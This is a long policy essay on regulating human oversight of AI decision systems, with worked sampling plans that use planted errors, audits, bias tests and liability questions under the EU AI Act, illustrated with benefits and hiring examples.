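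The regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. A team that misses exactly 10 per cent must therefore pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the plan allows no misses, 29 planted errors are enough:

0.9²⁹ = 4.7 per cent

If it allows one miss, the team can pass in two ways, with no misses or with one, and the test needs 46 planted errors:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 4.8 per cent

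Allowing two misses takes 61. All three plans protect claimants about equally well against a team at the limit, but they treat good teams very differently:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | A team that misses 5% fails | A team that misses 2% fails | A team that misses 1% fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 77% | 44% | 25% |
| 46 | 1 | 68% | 23% | 8% |
| 61 | 2 | 59% | 12% | 2% |
| 200 | 12 | 20% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

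A team whose miss rate was half the limit would still fail the shortest test three times in four. With 200 planted errors, which would add only 1 per cent to the year's work, the same team would pass four times in five. The agency should use 200 different errors, because if everyone saw the same 20, one unusually hard error could cause ten misses. The result would then be much less certain than the table shows.

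A law that set only a limit of "10 per cent" would leave it unclear whether a team that misses exactly 10 per cent of errors should usually pass or usually fail. In these plans, such a team nearly always fails. Under the American agricultural rules in *7 CFR Part 43*, however, a batch at the "acceptable quality level" passes about 95 per cent of the time. To pass a 10 per cent team at least that often, a test with 29 planted errors would have to allow six misses. A team that missed 20 per cent would then pass 64 per cent of the time.

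Auditors have an established version of this method. They test whether staff apply a company's internal control, such as a manager's approval of every payment, before relying on it. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company audits, the auditor first chooses a "tolerable rate" of deviations, which here is the highest share of payments without proper approval that the auditor would accept and still rely on the control as planned. An auditor who relies heavily on the control and does no other tests of it might choose 5 per cent or less, while an auditor who has other evidence might choose 10 per cent or more. If the tolerable rate is 5 per cent, finding no deviations in a sample of 60 supports relying on the control, but finding two or more may not.

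An AI regulator could also set the tolerable rate according to how much else protects the claimant. It couldn't copy the sample of 60 ordinary payments, because 60 ordinary recommendations would contain about six wrong ones, and only those can show whether a caseworker catches errors. The sample suits a signature check because any payment can show whether a manager signed.

Sound refusals are easier to find, so the agency can test the 5 per cent limit on wrong reversals with real cases that experts have confirmed. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American audit guide, lists the highest rate consistent with each result. If caseworkers overturn four of 200 sound refusals, their true rate could be as high as 4.6 per cent, so they pass, but a fifth reversal raises that figure to 5.2 per cent and they fail.

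### Teams and individuals

Suppose that nine of the ten caseworkers miss 2 per cent of errors and the tenth misses 42 per cent. If each receives 200 wrong recommendations a year, the nine together confirm 36 and the tenth confirms 84. The team's miss rate is then 6 per cent, well below the limit. Yet the tenth caseworker is responsible for 70 per cent of the wrongful refusals, and whether a claimant gets a fair review depends on which caseworker reviews the file.

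The agency can't solve this by using the team's test to assess each caseworker. The 200 planted errors come to only 20 per caseworker, too few to show that anyone meets the limit. If each caseworker were instead given 29 errors and had to catch them all, nearly half of those with a true miss rate of just 2 per cent would fail.

It makes more sense to look for strong evidence that an individual is doing badly. A rule that sent caseworkers with five or more misses out of 20 for coaching and a second test would pick out 95 per cent of those who miss 40 per cent of errors, and fewer than 1 per cent of those who miss 5 per cent. It would pick out only about a third of those who miss 20 per cent, so the agency should add up each person's results over several years. The burden of proof differs because the agency chose to rely on the team and should have to show that it works, whereas a caseworker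 could lose a job over bad luck.

### If caseworkers miss 40 per cent

In experiments, people checking AI output mostly did much worse than 10 per cent. If the caseworkers miss 40 per cent, they confirm 800 wrongful refusals a year, four times the tolerable number. The regulator can keep the 200 and solve for the AI's errors instead:

200 ÷ 0.4 = 500

The AI may then make only 500 wrong recommendations a year, not 2,000. Out of 20,000, its error rate must fall from 10 to 2.5 per cent, and what began as a limit on people has become a limit on the machine:

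| Caseworkers' miss rate | Wrong recommendations the AI may make |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,000 |
| 40% | 500 |
| 80% | 250 |

But the miss rate may rise as the AI improves. If the AI's errors fell to 500 but caseworkers missed 60 per cent of them, 300 people would still wrongly lose their benefits.

Otherwise the agency needs another safeguard, which would have to catch three-quarters of the 800 errors that get past the caseworkers. The auditors' standard includes a similar calculation, multiplying the chance of a misstatement by the chances that each successive check fails to find it. For the agency:

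0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 200 in 20,000

A second caseworker wouldn't be enough. If both had to confirm a refusal and their errors were independent, they would still confirm 16 per cent of the wrong ones, or 320 a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 560. If each independently overturned 5 per cent of sound refusals, adding the second caseworker would also nearly double the wrong reversals, from 900 to about 1,750.

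The AI could instead pass its least certain cases to staff to decide by hand. Suppose 5,000 such cases contained 1,500 of its errors. The other 500 errors would go to caseworkers, who would miss 200 of them and use up the whole allowance. Staff would then have to decide the 5,000 cases without any wrongful refusals, so the AI would need to hand over more cases or become more accurate.

Appeals are a poor substitute because, as O'Rourke notes, a claimant who eventually wins still has to find money for rent and food in the meantime. A regulator might count a refusal that the agency reverses within a week as a milder harm, but shouldn't treat it as harmless.

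### Which errors to plant

Some wrongful refusals do far more damage than others. Suppose that 400 of the AI's 2,000 errors would leave a household with no income. The regulator might tolerate reviewers missing 20 of these and 180 of the rest, which gives limits of 5 per cent for severe errors and 11.25 per cent for others. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent, reviewers would have to catch all of 59 planted errors.

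Severe errors would then be more common in the test than in real work, and the agency must correct for that. If caseworkers missed 4 per cent of severe errors and 12 per cent of others, a test with equal numbers of each would give an average miss rate of 8 per cent. In real work, where a fifth of errors are severe, the rate would be 10.4 per cent.

A single error rate that combines serious and minor faults is hard to interpret. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives an error rate of 44.5 per cent for denied, terminated or suspended benefits in 2023. The decision itself was wrong in only 17 per cent of cases, and many errors concerned unclear notices, late action or procedure. According to the agency's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*, the combined rate was 18.4 per cent in Idaho and 82.3 per cent in Georgia. Those figures alone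 can't show which state wrongly turned away a larger share of families.

An average can also hide a higher miss rate for particular groups. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 errors concern people who need an interpreter. If caseworkers miss 19 per cent of these errors and 7 per cent of the others, they miss 95 and 105, or 200 in total. The overall miss rate is 10 per cent, but the rate for people who need an interpreter is nearly twice the limit.

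Testing each group separately makes false failures more likely. A team that missed 2 per cent of errors in each of four groups would have a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one of the four 61-error tests. One failed test should therefore lead to a larger test for that group before the regulator concludes that there is a problem.

The agency should base its planted errors on its own AI's mistakes, since even agencies doing the same work can make different mistakes. O'Rourke examined American decisions to refuse benefits because a worker had earned too little to qualify. Incorrect wage records caused 98 per cent of the errors in Georgia but only 24 per cent in California. Nearly three-quarters of California's errors involved the procedure for checking a more recent period of earnings, although the refusal was still correct in those cases. Caseworkers trained to spot Georgia's errors might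 do well on a test based on those errors and still miss most of California's.

### Live audits, updates and breaches

Planted errors measure how well caseworkers detect only the kinds of error chosen for planting. To find out how many people are wrongly refused, the agency must also re-examine real decisions. The US Department of Labor already does this for unemployment benefits. According to O'Rourke, it reviews at least 150 cases a year in each state for each of three categories of denial.

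A sample of 150 refusals gives only a rough answer. A specimen report from the Department of Labor, based on 128 cases, shows an improper denial rate of 11.55 per cent, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. The agency's wrongful refusals would be rarer than that. If the agency were exactly at both limits, 200 of the 17,300 refusals that took effect each year would be wrong, so a sample of 150 would contain about two wrongful refusals.

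A sample of 500 would contain about six wrongful refusals if caseworkers missed 10 per cent of errors, and about 22 if they missed 40 per cent. It couldn't confirm that the agency was just under the limit, but it would reveal a large failure. If caseworkers passed the planted-error test and the audit then found 22 wrongful refusals, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot. The auditor should also sample claims that the AI didn't recommend refusing, because people whom the agency paid too little won't appear in a sample of refusals.

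After an AI update, the agency has to recalculate the limit and repeat the test. If the new version makes only 1,000 errors, tolerating 200 wrongful refusals would let the miss rate rise to 20 per cent. The regulator could instead keep the limit at 10 per cent, so that the number of wrongful refusals it tolerates falls to 100. Either way, the old test may consist largely of errors that the new version no longer makes. The agency could run both versions on the same past claims, have experts examine the claims on which the versions disagree, and plant the new version's mistakes in the next test.

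State agencies aim for 97 per cent "performance accuracy", a stricter measure than the share of correct decisions, and must reach at least 90.6 per cent. Under *DDS Quality Performance Support* (2025), SSA may request an improvement plan after one quarter below 90.6 per cent. After two consecutive quarters below it, SSA notifies those responsible in writing and allows six months to carry out a plan.

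The federal government can take over the decisions only if the agency also misses at least one of two processing-time thresholds. SSA's *Action we will take if a State agency does not meet the standards* (1991) provides up to 12 months of support after two quarters below standard. SSA's *Substantial Failure* (1991) adds a three-month adjustment period, then requires two more quarters below standard and the offer of a hearing. If the support lasts the full 12 months, the process takes at least 27 months, during which an agency making 800 wrongful refusals a year would make 1,800.

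That patience is easier to defend for a state agency, which SSA can't quickly replace, than for an AI system that the benefits agency could switch off the same day. Auditors respond faster when a control fails its test, relying on it less and reconsidering how much to check the accounts directly. The benefits agency could also act quickly, repeating a failed test within weeks because good teams sometimes fail. After a second failure, staff would decide by hand every case the AI recommended refusing until the team passed, and re-examine the refusals the team had confirmed since it last passed.

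Penalties also need care, because they can leave a state worse off for reducing its errors. SNAP's new rules give a temporary reprieve to states with payment error rates of 13.33 per cent or more. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent in a year and so lost the reprieve. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it may now owe about $100 million.

### Hiring, where people dispute the right answer

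Now suppose a large employer uses AI to recommend which job applicants to reject, and a recruiter confirms each rejection. The division that produced the 10 per cent limit no longer works, because nobody can say how many rejections are wrong. Two good recruiters may disagree about an applicant without either making a mistake. If they disagree about 20 per cent of applicants, scoring one against the other would give a 20 per cent error rate, however good both were.

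Waiting to see who does well in the job doesn't solve the problem, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done. Each year it could send 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants to interview without telling the interviewers that they had been rejected. It would be useful to know how many of them the interviewers liked, but the interviewers could have the same prejudices as the AI.

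Part of the original method still works, because some rejections are wrong by anyone's standard. The AI might overlook a nursing licence on the second page of a CV, or apply a requirement that wasn't in the advertisement. The employer can count such errors, set a tolerable number, plant more of them and use the same sampling plans. The employer could also count rejections that nine out of ten independent assessors consider wrong, although the assessors may share a bias. This miss rate would cover only clear errors, so a recruiter who caught every one could still judge the disputed applicants badly.

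For disputed cases, the employer can check how recruiters reach their decisions. SSA's measure of performance accuracy similarly counts a missing piece of medical evidence as an error even if including it wouldn't change the result. The employer could require recruiters to open the whole application and record a job-related reason before they see the AI's score. It could then use the auditors' method to look for deviations in a sample of 60 files, though a recruiter can follow every step and still reject the best applicant.

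The employer can also measure discrimination without deciding who deserved the job. It could submit 400 pairs of fictional applications, identical except for the applicant's sex. Suppose only the man gets through the recruiters' review in 30 pairs, and only the woman in 14. The gap is 16 pairs, or 4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 40.

Running the same pairs through the AI alone would show how much the recruiters help. If the AI's gap is 8 points, they have left half of it standing. A regulator that tolerated 2 points could set a limit in much the same way as for benefits:

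2 ÷ 8 = 25 per cent of the AI's gap

Somebody still has to choose the 2-point limit. Recruiters could reduce the average gap by favouring women in some pairs to offset favouring men in others, so the employer should report how many pairs favoured each sex as well as the difference. The test would also need far more than 400 pairs. At that size, a measured gap of 4 points could mean a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 7. Even if the true gap were only 1 point, showing that it was below 2 would take several thousand pairs.

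## Whether the law should state a number, and who should set it

The benefits agency's limit of 10 per cent depended on a decision to tolerate 200 wrongful refusals a year. Under the AI Act, the company that sells the AI would largely make that decision. A legislature could give the decision to somebody else in several ways. It could also require agencies to measure their miss rates without setting a limit.

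| What the law contains | Who chooses the rate | How the rate changes | What an authority enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate in the statute | Legislators | They amend the law | The rate |
| A rate for each use, in common specifications or a harmonised standard | The European Commission or a standards body | They revise the document | The rate, unless the provider meets the Act's requirements in another way |
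| A method for calculating the rate | The provider, or a regulator who fixes the tolerable harm | The provider recalculates it after each update | The calculation and the test |
| A duty to measure and publish | Nobody | – | The measuring and publishing |
| A duty to be effective, as now | Nobody in advance | – | Effectiveness, case by case |

### A rate in the statute

A rate in the statute would have more democratic authority than the alternatives, because elected politicians would have to vote for it. It would also be the hardest to correct, because changing it would take a new law. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the high-risk rules it postponed were due to apply. Even officials who can act without a new law may leave a number unchanged for years. The American test for people who read cervical smears still has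 ten slides, 17 years after officials proposed increasing the number to 20.

A single tolerable miss rate could also permit terrible results if the AI makes enough mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a Michigan system that accused unemployed people of benefit fraud and, if they didn't respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a human had reviewed, 44 per cent were still wrong.

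Suppose the reviewers saw the same mix of cases, with 930 false accusations in every 1,000, and confirmed all 70 true ones. If 44 per cent of the accusations they confirmed were wrong, they must have confirmed 55 false ones. Their miss rate would be 55 ÷ 930, or 6 per cent. They would have met a statutory limit of 10 per cent even though nearly half of the people they accused were innocent. The reviewers may have had easier cases, but the arithmetic is a good reason for any law that limits the miss rate to limit the AI's errors too.

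After a class action, Michigan promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud, but the promise didn't limit how many of those findings could be wrong.

### A rate for each use

*Article 41* of the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which could include a different miss rate for each use of AI, if two conditions are met. First, the Commission must have asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, failed to follow the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the EU's Official Journal must not have published a reference to a harmonised standard that covers the requirement, and the Commission must not expect it to do so within a reasonable period.

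The standards bodies missed their deadlines in 2025, so the first condition may already be met. This is uncertain because the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, cites a 2025 version of the request, which may have set new deadlines. The second condition is harder to meet, because a draft standard on human oversight has already been through a public enquiry in Germany and the Commission would struggle to argue that no standard is coming.

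If that standard had no pass mark, the Commission would still have to assess it before publishing the reference. It could decide that the standard does not adequately address fundamental rights, withhold the reference and write a common specification instead. Once it published the reference, it would lose that option and have to repeal any common specification on the same requirement, so a standard without a pass mark could replace a specification that had one.

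Common specifications under Article 41 can elaborate on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not on the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could therefore use them to require that test users catch 90 per cent of the errors in a provider's trial, but not that officers in a benefits office do the same. A provider may also depart from a specification if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

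Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of national representatives. Standards take longer, an average of six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed clearer rules on when to use common specifications. An AI system could go through many versions in four years, so a standard should contain a rule for recalculating the miss rate as well as the rate itself.

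Standards bodies are well placed to decide how to plant errors and how many to use, but they have much less authority to decide how many families may wrongly lose their benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the standards to leave some of the Act's difficult normative questions open. The Commission could decide how much harm is tolerable and leave the design of the test to the standards bodies.

### A method, or only a measurement

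Instead of stating a rate, the law could prescribe the calculation that produced the agency's 10 per cent, so that the limit adjusted to each system and update. But the provider could get almost any limit it wanted by choosing the tolerable harm. In the benefits example, different choices gave limits from 5 to 82 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to fix the tolerable harm, or at least cap it. The provider also couldn't finish the calculation alone, because it doesn't know how many claims each agency will handle.

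A duty to measure miss rates would postpone the choice of a limit. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes a stricter duty for public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use and giving evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would take part in deciding whether to approve the report.

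Developers would gather the evidence through experiments, studying first how members of the public used the algorithm, which is quick and cheap, and then how practitioners did. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it improved people's decisions and that people could provide the oversight the agency wanted. After adopting it, the agency would have to keep monitoring how people used it, because that can change over time.

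Green wants this evidence because people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that requiring oversight without evidence that it works gives the public a false sense of security and helps agencies adopt flawed systems.

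Green's two conditions can lead to different conclusions. A language model made the skin doctors more accurate, but they still left two-thirds of its errors uncorrected. To decide whether those doctors could "do the oversight", a regulator would have to say how many uncorrected errors were too many. Green's proposal therefore still requires a limit, though it does supply the data for setting one.

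Publishing miss rates without a limit works only if somebody reacts. Patients might avoid a hospital with a high rate, but benefit claimants can't take their claims to another agency, so pressure on the agency would have to come from politicians, auditors or journalists. Measuring miss rates is still a sensible first step, because a regulator who set a limit of 10 per cent today wouldn't know whether any agency could meet it.

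### Relying on effectiveness

Measurement still matters under the present law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider can't comply by warning people about automation bias without checking whether the warning worked. A breach could bring a substantial fine.

Automation bias is hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision is rarely enough to show it, and that re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records such as the time stamps on decisions. Review times are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers miss, so it would be better to measure how often they catch errors planted as a test.

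They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The requirement would then change with the research, without a vote on a new number. But providers would have to keep up with a large and unsettled literature, and a small company might prefer a pass-or-fail test.

### Oversight that isn't about catching errors

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for putting a person in the loop. The person may be there to:

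- correct errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual circumstances;
- take over or stop the system in an emergency;
- give reasons for a decision;
- protect the dignity of the people affected;
- take responsibility;
- show that somebody has done something about the risks;
- slow the system down;
- keep a job that automation would remove;
- help users deal with the system.

A miss rate measures only part of the first. Crootof and colleagues add that a regulator may want a person involved even if this makes the system less accurate.

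Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises research by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. She thinks people are not great at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. A claimant whose income fell in March might want to explain why to a person. An officer who listened and then explained the refusal would have done something worthwhile even if the AI was right to refuse the claim. An officer who had to meet a miss rate might skip that conversation to spend more time looking for errors.

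This is a good argument against treating a miss rate as a complete measure of oversight, but a weaker one against having a miss rate at all, because Article 14 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, and an officer can't do that without catching errors. The law could also require a hearing, and inspectors could check whether it took place. Fink also says that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and suit what people do well. If people can't catch enough of the AI's errors, the agency should find that out and use another safeguard.

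Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of a decision that follows fixed rules. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would have people make it, with an algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit. This leads to a harder objection, because a miss rate is easiest to define when rules determine the right answer, and that is also when a good AI least needs an overseer. When human judgement matters most, as in hiring, few errors are clear enough to count.

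That leaves miss rates a smaller but still important role. Many benefit decisions follow rules, but the AI in the example gets one refusal in ten wrong. When a decision needs little discretion but the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the work mainly to people unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped. The miss rate would be central to that research.

Two American regulators give more practical reasons not to set numerical error rates for people. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate pilots' error rates, and the FDA prefers to find the cause of a user's mistake and fix the design. The FAA's difficulty is mostly with rare emergencies, whereas a benefits officer decides thousands of similar cases a year, so the officer's error rate should be easier to estimate. The FDA's advice also applies to AI, and a provider should follow it before anyone measures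 a miss rate.

### Gaming the test

A limit on misses is a form of performance-based regulation, in which the law sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. This works badly if a company can achieve the result during the test without achieving it in normal use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

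An office could do something similar without software by cutting caseloads during the week of the test, sending only its best officers or planting errors that anyone would notice. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the errors, spread them through the year and compare the results with an audit of real decisions.

Providers could also avoid the limit by claiming an exception to the high-risk category. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers can assess for themselves whether an exception applies, including one for some systems that only support a human assessment. A strict limit would give them another reason to claim it. Providers could also meet a limit on misses by designing the system to make officers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias already encourages this, and that it harms deployers and the people whose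 cases officers wrongly overturn. A second limit, on false alarms, would reduce that risk.

### Precision and cost

A limit of 10 per cent looks more exact than the evidence behind it, because the tolerable harm is a judgement, the AI's error rate is an estimate and the test result depends on luck. If the law only requires oversight to be "effective", the same uncertainty remains, and each provider has to deal with it privately. A regulator could publish the range around its estimates and respond to a failed test with a longer one before punishing anybody. The FAA is similarly flexible about its limit of one in a billion.

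The burden of testing is a more serious problem. An office that handles 400 claims a year with an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would get about 20 wrong recommendations a year, fewer than the 29 planted errors that the shortest test requires. Langer and colleagues fear that such tests could overburden deployers. The European Parliament and Council took the burden on small firms seriously when they amended the Act in 2026. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures that help them learn. Having just relaxed that duty, legislators would probably not require every small office to run its own tests.

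Small offices could share the cost of testing. A provider could test officers from 20 of them together on the same set of errors, and each office would then only have to show that its staff had similar training and caseloads. This would reveal a badly designed screen but wouldn't show whether one particular office was careless, so the regulator would still need to audit a few offices at random.

### A licence to err, and rights

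A limit of 10 per cent could give an office that misses 40 per cent of errors a reason to improve, but an office that misses 9 per cent might see no reason to do better. To address this, a legislature could add the British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or a second, more ambitious target like those in English breast screening.

The objection based on rights is deeper. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the AI Act as a mixture of product safety law and fundamental rights law. Product safety law assumes that harm is measurable and that some level of risk is acceptable. Fundamental rights law asks whether an interference with a person's rights is proportionate, and tries to give that person the greatest possible protection. A mother who has wrongly lost her benefits is still entitled to them, even if she is one of the 200 people whose cases fall within the regulator's tolerated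 miss rate.

The limit should determine when a regulator intervenes against a system. It should have no effect on a wrongly refused claimant's right to appeal, to receive the money she is owed or to complain of discrimination. Refusing to set a limit wouldn't protect those rights any better, because the agency would still wrongly refuse people and nobody would have to count the errors.

Some uses may be wrong at any miss rate. Green gives the example of facial recognition in policing, which many critics consider unjust even if it is accurate. He argues that good oversight would make such systems harder to oppose, because agencies could point to it as a safeguard. A legislature should therefore decide whether to allow a use before anyone calculates a tolerable miss rate for it.

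### What a published rate would do in court

Meeting a limit wouldn't necessarily protect an agency from a lawsuit. If a provider follows a common specification, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. That presumption doesn't settle whether a claimant deserves compensation, and it covers the provider's system, not the way an agency uses it.

In negligence cases, some American courts use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

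cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

The agency could meet its limit and still be negligent by this formula. In the earlier example, 15 minutes per case produced a miss rate of 10 per cent, and another five minutes would have prevented 100 wrongful refusals a year at a cost of €100,000. If each refusal did €1,500 of harm, the extra time would have prevented €150,000 of harm. A court that accepted those figures could find that the agency should have spent the money.

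Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, would give compliance more weight by having courts treat following a widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas has already created a safe harbour for developers that follow a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, or another nationally recognised one. Such protection gives companies a strong reason to comply, but if the standard were only a checklist, it could protect a company whose overseers approved everything. So a legislature that offers protection from lawsuits should ask for a measured result in return.

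Exceeding the limit would help a claimant but wouldn't prove her claim. If the agency's caseworkers missed 40 per cent of errors and overturned 5 per cent of sound refusals, only 800 of the 17,900 refusals that took effect, or 4.5 per cent, would be wrong, so the claimant would still have to show that hers was one of them. Htin notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive can require courts to presume that an AI caused harm when its complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how. The directive covers defective products, so it would be more useful against the AI's provider than against the agency.

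A published rate would be stronger evidence of what the agency knew. An agency that reported a miss rate of 40 per cent and did nothing for a year would struggle to argue that the next wrongful refusal was unforeseeable. If measurement were voluntary, its lawyers might therefore advise against it. Compulsory measurement would solve that problem, but the agency would still have a reason to choose an easy test. The law could weaken that incentive by barring courts from treating the rate alone as proof of negligence, while letting claimants show that the agency had ignored it.

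A high miss rate could also cause trouble under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a decision can count as automated if the automated result was decisive, even if a person has the power to make the decision. A claimant could argue that officers who miss 80 per cent of the AI's errors aren't really deciding. The agency could reply that the officers would have made the same mistakes without the AI, as most of the lung pathologists did, so a court would also need to know how often officers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation.

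Test scores could also expose individual officers to blame. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin thinks the driver became a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a system that required the driver to watch constantly but rarely to act. A published rate for the whole team could protect an officer from similar treatment. If all ten caseworkers miss about 40 per cent of errors, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the caseload than one person's carelessness.

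An individual officer's test score could mislead a court. An officer with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would miss at least two of ten planted errors about a quarter of the time, and a claimant's lawyer could present that result as a miss rate of 20 per cent or more. A law that requires testing should therefore specify who may see individual scores and whether anyone may use them in court.
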